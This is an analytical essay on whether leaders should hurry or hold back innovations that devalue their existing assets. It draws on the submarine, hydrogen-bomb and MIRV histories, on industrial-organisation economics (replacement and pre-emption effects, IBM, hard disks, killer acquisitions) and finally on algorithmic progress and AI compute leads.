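The victory at Trafalgar, six days after the Dorothea trial, made the question less urgent. Pitt died in January 1806, and the next government had no use for Fulton. When arbitrators considered his claim for payment, he told them that even £20,000 a year would not make him withhold his inventions if his own country needed them. Britain could not keep the weapon from others by declining to use it. Fulton took his inventions back to the United States, where Congress voted $5,000 for trials in 1810.

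Britain lost nothing by refusing the submarine, and accepting it would probably have done no harm either, because a useful one needed engines and torpedoes that did not exist until late in the nineteenth century. In January 1901, with France already building submarines, Rear-Admiral Arthur Wilson, who was responsible for British warship design, still argued much as St Vincent had, writing that Britain could not stop the invention but could avoid encouraging it. The navy launched its first submarine that year. The danger St Vincent had warned of came more than a century later, in April 1917, when German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping.

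### The American lead in atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the table, the American warhead counts come from declassified government totals, and the Soviet counts are estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio | Margin |
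|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 169 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 294 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 | 791 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 | 1,049 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 2,222 |

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, known in 1949 as the "Super", uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse. Its main fuel, deuterium, is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more of it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists that advised the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and damage an area 20 to 100 times as large.

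By that measure, the residual value of an atomic bomb was between 0.01 and 0.05 of a Super. The American margin of 791 bombs in 1952 was worth 8 to 40 Supers. If the Soviet Union had built Supers and the United States had not, a few dozen would have offset that margin.

Counting bombs leaves out their cost, however. The Super of 1949 needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, to start the reaction, and the reactors that made tritium could make plutonium instead. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) calculate in *The H-Bomb* that making each kilogram of tritium meant giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. The committee could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper or more expensive per square mile of damage. If a Super destroyed 50 times the area at 50 times the cost, atomic bombs would lose none of their value.

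That estimate held only for the design of the time. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, at the Los Alamos laboratory, found a way to use a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned, which removed the need for large amounts of tritium. But even the new design needed a fission bomb as its trigger, so the experience and materials behind the old stockpile remained useful, unlike the older battleships after 1906.

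### The moral case and the strategic case

The committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime work at Los Alamos, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to make it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed in a minority annex that other countries be invited to join a pledge not to build such weapons.

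Many of the General Advisory Committee's objections to the Super were moral. The majority thought it could become a weapon of genocide, since nobody could confine its effects to military targets. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". These objections would have applied equally to a country with no atomic bombs.

Other arguments depended on the American lead. The majority wrote that the country's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in retaliation as a Super. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum that the Atomic Energy Commission sent to President Truman in November, went further, warning that the new bomb might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry a larger one than any aircraft could. It added that by 1956, Supers might do little to increase the area the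 United States could destroy, compared with the same effort spent on atomic bombs. But the commissioners thought that the Russians could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans.

Three of the five commissioners advised against the Super. Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and Lilienthal, the chairman, argued that the Super might reduce the country's overall strength. Gordon Dean replied that renouncing it would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed.

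The scientists' views had changed more than once. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that Oppenheimer and Conant supported work on the Super from early 1947 until September 1949, despite some doubts, and turned against it after the Soviet atomic test. Fermi opposed it on moral grounds in 1945 but urged it in 1947. The proposed bomb was just as destructive in 1947, so the moral objection alone can't explain the change. The new factors in the autumn of 1949 were a Soviet atomic bomb and a proposal to rush the Super's development.

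Truman sided with the advocates of building the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from building one. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

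### What a test tells a rival

By 1952 the Americans had a design that would probably work, and the argument moved to whether to test it. Oppenheimer chaired a panel of State Department consultants that wanted to postpone the test and leave the decision to the next president. The panel's memorandum is in the U.S. State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*. Vannevar Bush, a panel member who had run American scientific research during the war, testified in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of a simple agreement to hold no more tests. Such an agreement would have been self-policing because each side could detect the other's explosions. He also thought the test would help the Soviet programme.

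Bush had reason to think so, because he had headed the panel that reviewed the fallout from the Soviet atomic test of 1949. American scientists had learned from that fallout what type of bomb it was and a good deal about how the Russians had made it.

On 1 November 1952, the United States carried out a ten-megaton test called Mike. Hirsch and Mathews argue that its fallout may have given the Soviet Union the central idea of the Teller-Ulam design, which was to highly compress the fuel. Compressed fuel releases neutrons so densely that heavy atoms absorb many at once and turn into unusual isotopes and even new elements. Mike's debris contained two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, and a good laboratory could infer the compression from such products. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews that this was probably what happened, though he could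 not prove it. He also said British scientists had told him they found the idea this way, from Soviet debris the Americans had given them.

The Soviet side of this claim now looks weak. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argues that evidence of dense neutrons would not have been enough without a further clue. A declassified Soviet report, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), poses a more serious problem. It describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of fallout, conducted between March and June 1954, during a later series of American tests. For Mike, the report cites only a sample from March 1953, with about a hundredth of the radioactivity needed for a thorough analysis. Even in 1954, after aircraft had flown about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, the scientists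 concluded that the American bombs were similar to the Soviet one of August 1953, which used an older design.

The Soviet Union still learned from Mike that a very large hydrogen bomb could work, and that may have mattered more than the chemistry. Hirsch and Mathews quote Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test. A leader that tests a new weapon may keep the design secret, but it can hardly hide that such a weapon is possible.

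Espionage may also have given away more than Bethe believed. He thought the spy Klaus Fuchs, who left Los Alamos in 1946, could have passed on only the failed early design. But Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, points out that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had already proposed using radiation to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. Goncharov treats this as the prototype of the Teller-Ulam design, although the Americans took five years to see its full value.

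### What happened to the lead, and whether waiting would have worked

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb with fusion fuel on 12 August 1953. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response*, it yielded 400 kilotons, far less than Mike, but unlike Mike, it was small enough to drop from an aircraft. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped a bomb that used Teller and Ulam's two-stage principle. The United States did not drop a thermonuclear bomb from the air until May 1956. Goncharov, who worked at a Russian weapons laboratory, concludes that Soviet designers had matched the Americans by 1955.

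In 1955 the United States still had 12 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, a margin of 2,222, and its factories were adding far more each year. But a few dozen Soviet bombs could now destroy most large American cities, so that margin was much less useful to a country that wanted to avoid such an attack than it would have been a few years before.

It is unclear whether the United States could have kept its lead by waiting. Goncharov dates the Soviet theoretical work to 1946, nearly four years before Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet intelligence had reports of the American project from 1945. The Nuclear Museum describes the Soviet programme as a response to a perceived American threat, so American restraint might have removed some of the motive. But Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen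 restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have gone ahead.

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given. He wrote that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever offered solid reasons for expecting the Russians to follow an American example. But Bundy thought the United States should have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure it had a working bomb without a test that the other would detect. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea in their annex, but nobody put it to Truman. Bundy was not neutral, since he had been secretary to the 1952 panel.

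York compared the American and Soviet thermonuclear programmes and found that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up in time. This would have been another fast-second policy, relying on detection aircraft instead of naval intelligence. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

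The case for a one-sided promise is weak, because Soviet work was well under way and Sakharov's judgement should be taken seriously. Offering a test ban is much easier to defend. Even if Stalin had refused or later broken it, the United States would have lost little, because it could detect a test and rely on its large stock of atomic bombs while it caught up.

### Several warheads on one missile

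In August 1968 the United States first flew missiles that could send separate warheads to separate targets, a technology called MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle". The Pentagon publicly defended it mainly as a way to overwhelm the anti-missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. In June 1970 the Air Force began to deploy the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, and in 1971 the Navy followed with submarine missiles that carried about ten.

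The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles in underground silos, 1,000 of them Minutemen. When each missile had one warhead, neither side could gain by attacking the other's silos. An attacker would need perhaps two warheads for each silo, because some would fail or miss, so it would use up more missiles than it destroyed. Aiming two warheads at every American silo would have taken 2,108 missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600.

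Putting several warheads on each missile reversed this. The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 211 of these missiles could aim two warheads at every American silo. The Soviet Union eventually had 308. If each warhead had a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, about 95 silos would survive such an attack.

Soviet missiles were generally larger than American ones, which had mattered less when each missile carried a single warhead. The Soviet SS-18 could lift about seven times as much as the American Minuteman III. By inventing multiple-warhead missiles, the United States therefore made the Soviet advantage in lifting capacity more valuable. The first Soviet missiles with multiple warheads entered service around the end of 1974. By the early 1980s, Soviet land-based missiles carried about 6,000 warheads and American ones about 2,150.

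Critics had foreseen this. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. That spring, at the first strategic arms talks, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, which would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first proper test. The ban would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had always refused. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its programme catch up. Neither side pressed the matter, and the agreement they signed in 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads.

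Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during these talks, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Defenders of the decision reply that the Soviet Union would have built the weapon anyway. It had been testing missiles with three warheads since August 1968, though it probably could not aim them separately, and its government approved development of the SS-18 in September 1969. That was nine months before the first Minuteman III deployment but a year after the first American flight tests, so the Soviet Union may still have been copying the United States. The programme was also years from producing a working weapon, as the Soviet Union did not flight-test separately aimed warheads until 1973.

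The vulnerability affected only part of the American force. About half of American strategic warheads were on submarines, which Soviet missiles could not target, and others were on bombers. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, concluded that the silos' weakness did not by itself leave the country open to attack, because no enemy could destroy the silos, submarines and bombers all at once.

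### What separates the cases

| | Submarine, 1804–05 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | MIRV, from 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close a rival was | No country had a useful submarine | Soviet theorists had begun work in 1946 | Soviet flight tests began five years after American ones |
| What happened to the old assets | Warships kept their value for a century, then became vulnerable | Atomic bombs still worked, but a lead in numbers counted for less | Silo missiles still worked, but an enemy could destroy them first |
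| Whether a shared limit was available | No | Possibly, as a ban on tests, but nobody offered it to Moscow | Possibly, until the tests were complete |

Fisher's defenders took the closeness of rivals as a reason to hurry. A close rival makes one-sided restraint risky, but it also shortens the leader's head start, so the leader gains less from devaluing its existing weapons. The United States tested Mike about three years before the Soviet two-stage bomb, and its head start with MIRV was between four and five years. Britain's head start with Dreadnought was no longer than these, but Britain could use it to build ships that would still be useful when Germany's arrived. The head start in MIRV gave the United States more warheads but did not protect its silos once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too.

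Unlike Dreadnought, none of the three weapons made the old assets useless for their main job. The old bombs and missiles could do as much damage as before, but a rival could now threaten the country that owned them or the silos that held them. Building more of the new weapon does not remove that threat. A country that a rival can devastate with a few dozen bombs stays exposed no matter how many it builds. The model with thirty old ships leaves out this kind of loss because it only compares totals.

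For the hydrogen bomb and MIRV, the best chance of a shared limit came before the leader had finished testing. Satellites and radar could follow a missile test, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. The 1979 strategic arms treaty therefore counted every missile of a type that had been flight-tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. Before 1968, a ban on such tests could have kept the weapon from existing. After testing it, the United States would have had to ask the Soviet Union to give up a weapon that the Americans already knew how to build.

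## Why an incumbent may hold back or hurry an innovation

St Vincent feared that a new weapon would undo Britain's lead at sea, and Gordon Dean feared leaving one to a rival. Economists have worked through both arguments for firms, whose gains and losses are easier to count because they can be measured in profits. They call a firm that already dominates a market the *incumbent* and compare it with a newcomer trying to enter.

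### The replacement effect

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its present product and would earn 140 from a better one. It gains only 40 by inventing the better product, because the other 100 replaces profit it already had (the *replacement effect*). A newcomer that invented the same product and drove the incumbent out would gain the whole 140, so it would pay more than three times as much for the invention.

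In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow analyzed the incentive to invent ways of lowering production costs. He assumed that only the incumbent could invent in its own market, so no rival could take its existing profit if it did nothing. He considered a market closer to competitive if newcomers could enter with their own inventions. He also assumed that no one could copy an invention, so the inventor would collect everything the invention could earn.

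Arrow's result holds less reliably for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, that an incumbent can often sell the old product beside the new one and charge different customers different prices. In the model of *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that can sell both has more reason to innovate than a newcomer if the new product is the better of the two. The newcomer has the stronger incentive, as in Arrow's result, if the new product makes the old one obsolete for everybody. In the terms used for battleships, the replacement effect is strongest when the old product's residual value is close to 0.

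### The pre-emption effect

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery changed Arrow's first assumption by letting a newcomer compete for the same invention. In their model, the incumbent and the newcomer bid for a patent through research spending. The firm that spends more is certain to win, and the patent permanently excludes everyone else from the new technology.

Suppose the newcomer wins and the incumbent keeps selling the old product. The two then share the market, with the incumbent earning 50 a year and the newcomer 60. The incumbent would earn 140 if it innovated, so it loses 90 by not innovating. The newcomer has only 60 to gain, so the incumbent outbids it. This is the *pre-emption effect*. It arises because competition reduces total profit. The two firms together earn 110, which is 30 less than the 140 a single firm would earn, and that 30 is the difference between the incumbent's 90 and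 the newcomer's 60.

In Arrow's model, the incumbent compares innovating with the status quo, while in Gilbert and Newbery's it compares innovating with a rival having the invention. The two results are compatible, and a single market can show both.

Suppose a product costs $60 to make and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist would charge $80, sell 20 units and make a profit of $400. If an invention cut the cost to $40, a monopolist using it would charge $70. A newcomer with the invention could charge no more than $60, because the incumbent could undercut any higher price using the old method. If the invention cut the cost to $10 instead, the best price would be $55. This is below the old cost, so the incumbent could not profitably undercut a newcomer charging it. Arrow called an invention of this size *drastic*.

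| | Cost falls from $60 to $40 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 (drastic) |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit with the new method | $900 | $2,025 |
| Newcomer's profit with the new method | $800 | $2,025 |
| Incumbent's gain if no rival can invent it | $500 | $1,625 |
| Incumbent's gain if a rival otherwise would | $900 | $2,025 |

With no rival, the incumbent gains less than a newcomer would in both columns. When a rival is certain to succeed, the incumbent gains more than the newcomer from the smaller invention and the same amount from the drastic one. An incumbent therefore has the strongest reason to innovate first when its old product could still compete with the new one.

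Gilbert lists other conditions for the pre-emption result. The patent must be the only way into the market, the incumbent must have no competitors in the old product, and a newcomer that wins the patent must be unable to sell it to the incumbent. If several similar firms already share the market and the improvement is small, a newcomer may have more to gain than any of them.

### When nobody knows who will succeed

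Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied to Gilbert and Newbery with a model, first published in 1983, in which research spending raises a firm's chance of making a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. The incumbent spends less than the challenger because it collects its old profit until someone makes the discovery, and faster research would end that profit sooner. The challenger has no old profit to lose, so it spends more, and the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time.

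The earlier example gives a rough idea of where the balance lies. Let p be the probability that a newcomer will succeed if the incumbent does nothing. The incumbent's expected gain from innovating is then

40 × (1 − p) + 90 × p = 40 + 50p

This is more than the newcomer's 60 if p is above 0.4. If the invention is drastic, so that a successful newcomer takes all 140 and leaves the incumbent with nothing, the incumbent's expected gain is 40 + 100p, which is below the newcomer's 140 unless the newcomer is certain to succeed. Reinganum's model, a more complicated race over time, also gives the incumbent the weaker incentive when the innovation is drastic. For smaller innovations, either firm can have the stronger incentive. Gilbert says it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer, provided the old technology is a close substitute for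 the new.

An incumbent with a strong lead in research may not need to hurry. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in models without luck, the smallest advantage lets the leader behave like a monopolist and still beat its rival. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, where the boat in front only has to make sure that no other boat can pass. Britain followed this policy when it let France build the first ironclads. Luck makes it riskier, because a rival may succeed before the leader has time to respond. A leader that relies on what it already knows may also let its spending fall. In simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski, a firm that is behind often outspends the leader for this reason.

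### Who owns the old stock

The replacement effect concerns profit from future sales. A new model also reduces the value of existing durable goods, such as computers and cars, to whoever owns them. How much this loss matters to the innovator depends on whether it has already sold the goods.

The theory began in 1972, when the economist Ronald Coase described a problem that *Durable Goods Theory for Real World Markets* (Waldman, 2003) calls time inconsistency. After selling a durable product at a high price, a firm is tempted to sell more of it for less, although it would have been better off promising not to. *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (Bulow, 1986) extended the idea to how long a firm makes its products last. In the second period of Bulow's model, a seller deciding whether to make one more unit considers the effect on the price of everything it sells in that period, but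 ignores the effect on units it sold earlier because it no longer owns them. A firm that rents out its products still owns them, so it considers the loss in value on all of them.

Customers pay less at the start if they expect the seller to devalue what they bought. In one of Bulow's examples, a firm that rents builds 45 units designed to last both periods and makes a profit of 4,050. A firm that has to sell makes 40 units, only half of which survive into the second period, then makes 35 more, for a profit of 3,725. The seller would be better off if it could promise not to devalue what it had sold.

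Bulow admitted that a product's physical lifespan is only a stand-in for how often a firm brings out a new model, which matters more. A textbook, for example, lasts for decades, but a new edition can ruin its resale value. When a student asked the law professor John Kaplan whether the previous edition of his textbook would do, Kaplan replied that no intelligent author would revise a book in a way that left the old edition good enough.

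A seller can gain by making old units obsolete, as Intel could with its processors, but an owner that uses its own equipment, such as the Royal Navy, bears the loss itself. A renter can return the equipment when the contract ends, leaving the loss with the owner. An AI company is in this position with any chips it rents.

A firm that rents out its products should therefore be more cautious about replacing them. Bulow found that IBM's revenue fitted a related prediction, that a dominant firm sells more and rents less as competition grows. Rentals brought in 73 percent of IBM's revenue in 1970 and 23 percent in 1983, although the earlier figure seems to include services. Bulow warned that tax changes and other influences may explain part of the shift. *Business Week* wrote in 1984 that selling its machines freed IBM to introduce new ones more often.

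### Hard disk makers and the smaller drive

Most desktop computers in the 1980s used 5.25-inch hard disks. In the 1990s they switched to 3.5-inch disks, and firms that made only the older size had disappeared by the end of the decade. Established makers were slower than newcomers to introduce the smaller disk. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) asked how much of this delay came from the replacement effect, which he calls cannibalization.

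The data cover the industry from 1981 to 1998 and come from the annual *DISK/TREND Reports*. Igami (2011), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and so how much sales of the new disk would reduce sales of the old. He then worked out each firm's production costs and its profit for any number of competitors. Finally, he inferred the cost of introducing the new disk from when firms introduced it, assuming that they looked ahead and expected their rivals to look ahead too. He used these estimates to simulate the industry's history with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

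The established firms had strong reasons to get in first, and making the change cost them much less than it cost newcomers. They still held back, and cannibalization explains at least 57 percent of the gap between them and the newcomers. The estimate was 51 percent in the 2011 version. This weakens the common explanation that large old firms are simply bad at change, because these firms were better placed to make the new disk but had less reason to.

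The percentage depends on the model, particularly its assumption that firms correctly predicted the industry's future. But the direction of the finding fits the theory. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the only reward for going first is keeping the newcomer out. Many firms could make the smaller disk, so no established maker could keep the others out by being first.

### IBM replaces its own computers

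IBM had about two-thirds of the American computer market in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. Its machines could not run each other's programs, so a customer that outgrew one had to rewrite its software for the next. In December 1961 a secret task force recommended replacing every existing line with a single family of compatible computers. IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964. By IBM's account, the project cost $5 billion over four years, twice the company's 1962 revenue.

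The replacement effect should have been strong. IBM's old machines were highly profitable, and it probably owned many of those that the new ones would make obsolete, since rentals were still about two-thirds of its revenue in 1966. Some managers resisted the change. Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* describes how Bob Evans, who championed System/360, feared that John Haanstra's division, which made the popular 1401 computer, would work on a successor to the 1401 instead. Haanstra's superiors made him chairman of the task force that drew up the plan, largely to get his signature on it.

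IBM also had a lot to lose by waiting. Honeywell brought out a cheaper computer, the Honeywell 200, with software that let it run programs written for the 1401. Boyer (2004), in *The 360 Revolution*, notes that by 1963 five competitors had machines better than IBM's in some respects. But the task force had reported before most of this happened, and it had another reason for the change, since a single design would have saved money even without a rival. Evans recalled that IBM was spending most of its development money on keeping so many different designs going.

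Going first was also risky for IBM. O'Reilly's *Case Study*, a chapter from a book by the project's leader, Fred Brooks, describes the "boldest decision" as stopping development of the old lines while competitors could sell computers compatible with them. The gamble worked, and customers ordered more than 1,000 machines in the first month, with many buying their first computer. In 1989, products based on the System/360 design still brought in more than half of IBM's revenue. According to History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing*, the upheaval was so great that IBM never again launched a computer incompatible with its existing ones. From then on, IBM raised the residual value of its customers' software, and new models were cheaper for them.

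This is one famous success, so it cannot show how often the pre-emption effect is stronger. Leading firms do often keep innovating. Kiedaisch cites a review of 33 studies, 25 of which found that firms that innovate tend to keep innovating, while only two found little persistence. But most innovations don't threaten the innovator's main product, so the review is weak evidence about firms in IBM's position.

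### Buying an invention in order to stop it

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a newcomer with a patent could not sell it to the incumbent. If the newcomer can sell it, the incumbent in the first example would pay up to 90 for a patent worth 60 to the newcomer. The incumbent can then decide whether to use the invention, and the replacement effect gives it a reason not to.

The drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone treatment with its drug Acthar. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects. They compared projects bought by companies that already had a similar drug, meaning one that worked the same way against the same kind of disease, with projects bought by other companies.

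Overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely than the others to continue after the purchase, although the two groups had looked alike before it. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and a long time left on its patent, where the replacement effect should be strongest. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the American competition authorities. An estimated 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions studied, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project.

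The result held among companies with a single drug, which counts against the innocent explanation that buyers drop the weakest of several projects. The consulting firm Economists Incorporated, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. It also questions how much the effect matters, since only about a fifth of acquired projects continue regardless of the buyer. The clustering of deals below the reporting threshold is harder to explain away and makes a deliberate strategy more likely.

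### From firms to states

The replacement effect can be stronger for a state than for any firm. An incumbent firm with no rivals gains a little from a better product, but a state that wants to stay ahead of another can lose by inventing a better weapon. In the model with thirty old ships, the leader's lead fell from six years to 2.2 when it built the new type first, and would have fallen to 1.2 if the rival had built it first.

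The pre-emption effect arises between firms because competition shrinks the total profit, so the incumbent has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. The effect is weaker between two states that care only about the gap between them, because whatever one loses the other gains. In the ship example, going first instead of second is worth one year to the leader and one year to the rival. The leader has no special reason to try harder, though it may have more money and better shipyards.

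A state therefore needs a much higher likelihood of a rival than a firm does to justify hurrying. If p is the chance that the rival will build the new type, the leader's expected lead from waiting is 6 − 4.8p years, which is less than 2.2 only when p is above about 0.8. The incumbent firm in the first example would gain from innovating even if p were 0, provided the research cost less than its gain of 40. The 0.8 depends on the invented numbers, and a longer head start or a higher residual value would lower it.

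States care about saving money as well as relative strength, because a weapon that does the same job for less leaves more for other things. But a new weapon rarely brings the kind of benefit that System/360 brought IBM, which was revenue from new customers that didn't come at anyone else's expense. The profit motive also doesn't limit what a state will spend. Arrow thought governments should finance research for this reason, since an agency that doesn't need to make a profit can pay for inventions that no firm would.

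The patent assumption fails most clearly. A firm that owns an invention can sue to stop others using it, so a drug company can buy a competitor's project and shelve it. Britain had no such power over Fulton. Arrow also observed that using information productively reveals at least part of it, as happened with the Mike test. A state that shelves a weapon delays only its own version. To stop a rival's, it needs a treaty that the rival will accept and that both can check.

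## Whether a better algorithm makes a compute stockpile worth less

A breakthrough in algorithms may devalue a compute stockpile much less than Dreadnought devalued older battleships, because a company can usually run a better training method on the chips it already owns.

The argument that a better algorithm makes a leader's extra chips worth little is weakest in its conclusion, which holds only if the leader has no good use for the chips the algorithm frees. The first premise is that a better algorithm reaches a given capability with less compute, which is true by definition. The next is that rivals soon learn the algorithm and can then do with a few chips what used to take the leader's many. Whether rivals learn it varies from case to case.

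### Effective compute

*Effective compute* puts chips and methods into one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold, and 5 units of compute do the work that 50 did before. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats effective compute as the key input for training and running AI systems.

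Capability rises with effective compute, but more and more slowly. A common approximation is that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, which makes capability a logarithm:

capability = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

In support of this, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of general ability, built from many AI tests, that rises in step with the logarithm of compute.

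Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a rival has 10. The table shows how a tenfold better algorithm changes each side's capability, depending on who has it.

| Who has the better algorithm | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the leader | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When both sides have the better algorithm, the leader's tenfold lead is worth what it was before. The residual value of its chips is still 1, because each side's chips do ten times the useful work. The lead in time doesn't change either. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that pace, a rival needs about 20 months to multiply its compute by ten, with or without the new algorithm. In the model with thirty old ships, by contrast, the new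 type cut the leader's lead from 6 years to 2.2.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its single-number measure of algorithmic progress misses improvements that help large and small training runs differently. These are the improvements that shrink or widen a compute lead.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it. With cheaper hardware or better algorithms, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which they call the *access effect*, and a given budget reaches a higher level, which they call the *performance effect*.

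The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

People who expect devaluation tend to look only at the access effect. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As methods improve, the large investor reaches a new capability first, the company later and the individual last. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack. The leader keeps losing its monopoly on particular capabilities and gaining new ones, so the value of its compute depends heavily on whether the newest capabilities are worth more than the ones it no longer has to itself.

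That example assumes that nobody raises their spending and that everyone gets each improvement at once. In practice, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that better methods now spread mainly through staff changing employers, leaks, and independent discovery by rivals. Higher spending and less publication both favour the large investor.

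Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute and methods each contributed to performance in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train them, allowing for each model's release date and developer. Over the period, methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient (0.9 orders of magnitude), while the compute behind the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold (3.7 orders of magnitude). Compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance at the start and 88 percent at the end.

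Methods mattered much more at lower scores. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold. The access effect was therefore strong at a fixed level of performance, but compute still determined who led.

Good methods also spread unevenly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer did, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, some models were 40 times as efficient as others. They estimated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of compute, so the figures describe an earlier stage of the industry.

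### How a compute lead can shrink

A lead is worth less on a task with a fixed standard once rivals can also meet it. Suppose a task needs 50 units of effective compute. A leader with 100 can do it, and a rival with 10 cannot. After a shared tenfold improvement they have 1,000 and 100, so both can, and the leader's extra 900 units give it no advantage on that task. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer adds little in either case. Some dangers may work the same way. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a model able to guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon would already cause most of the harm, and a better model would add less.

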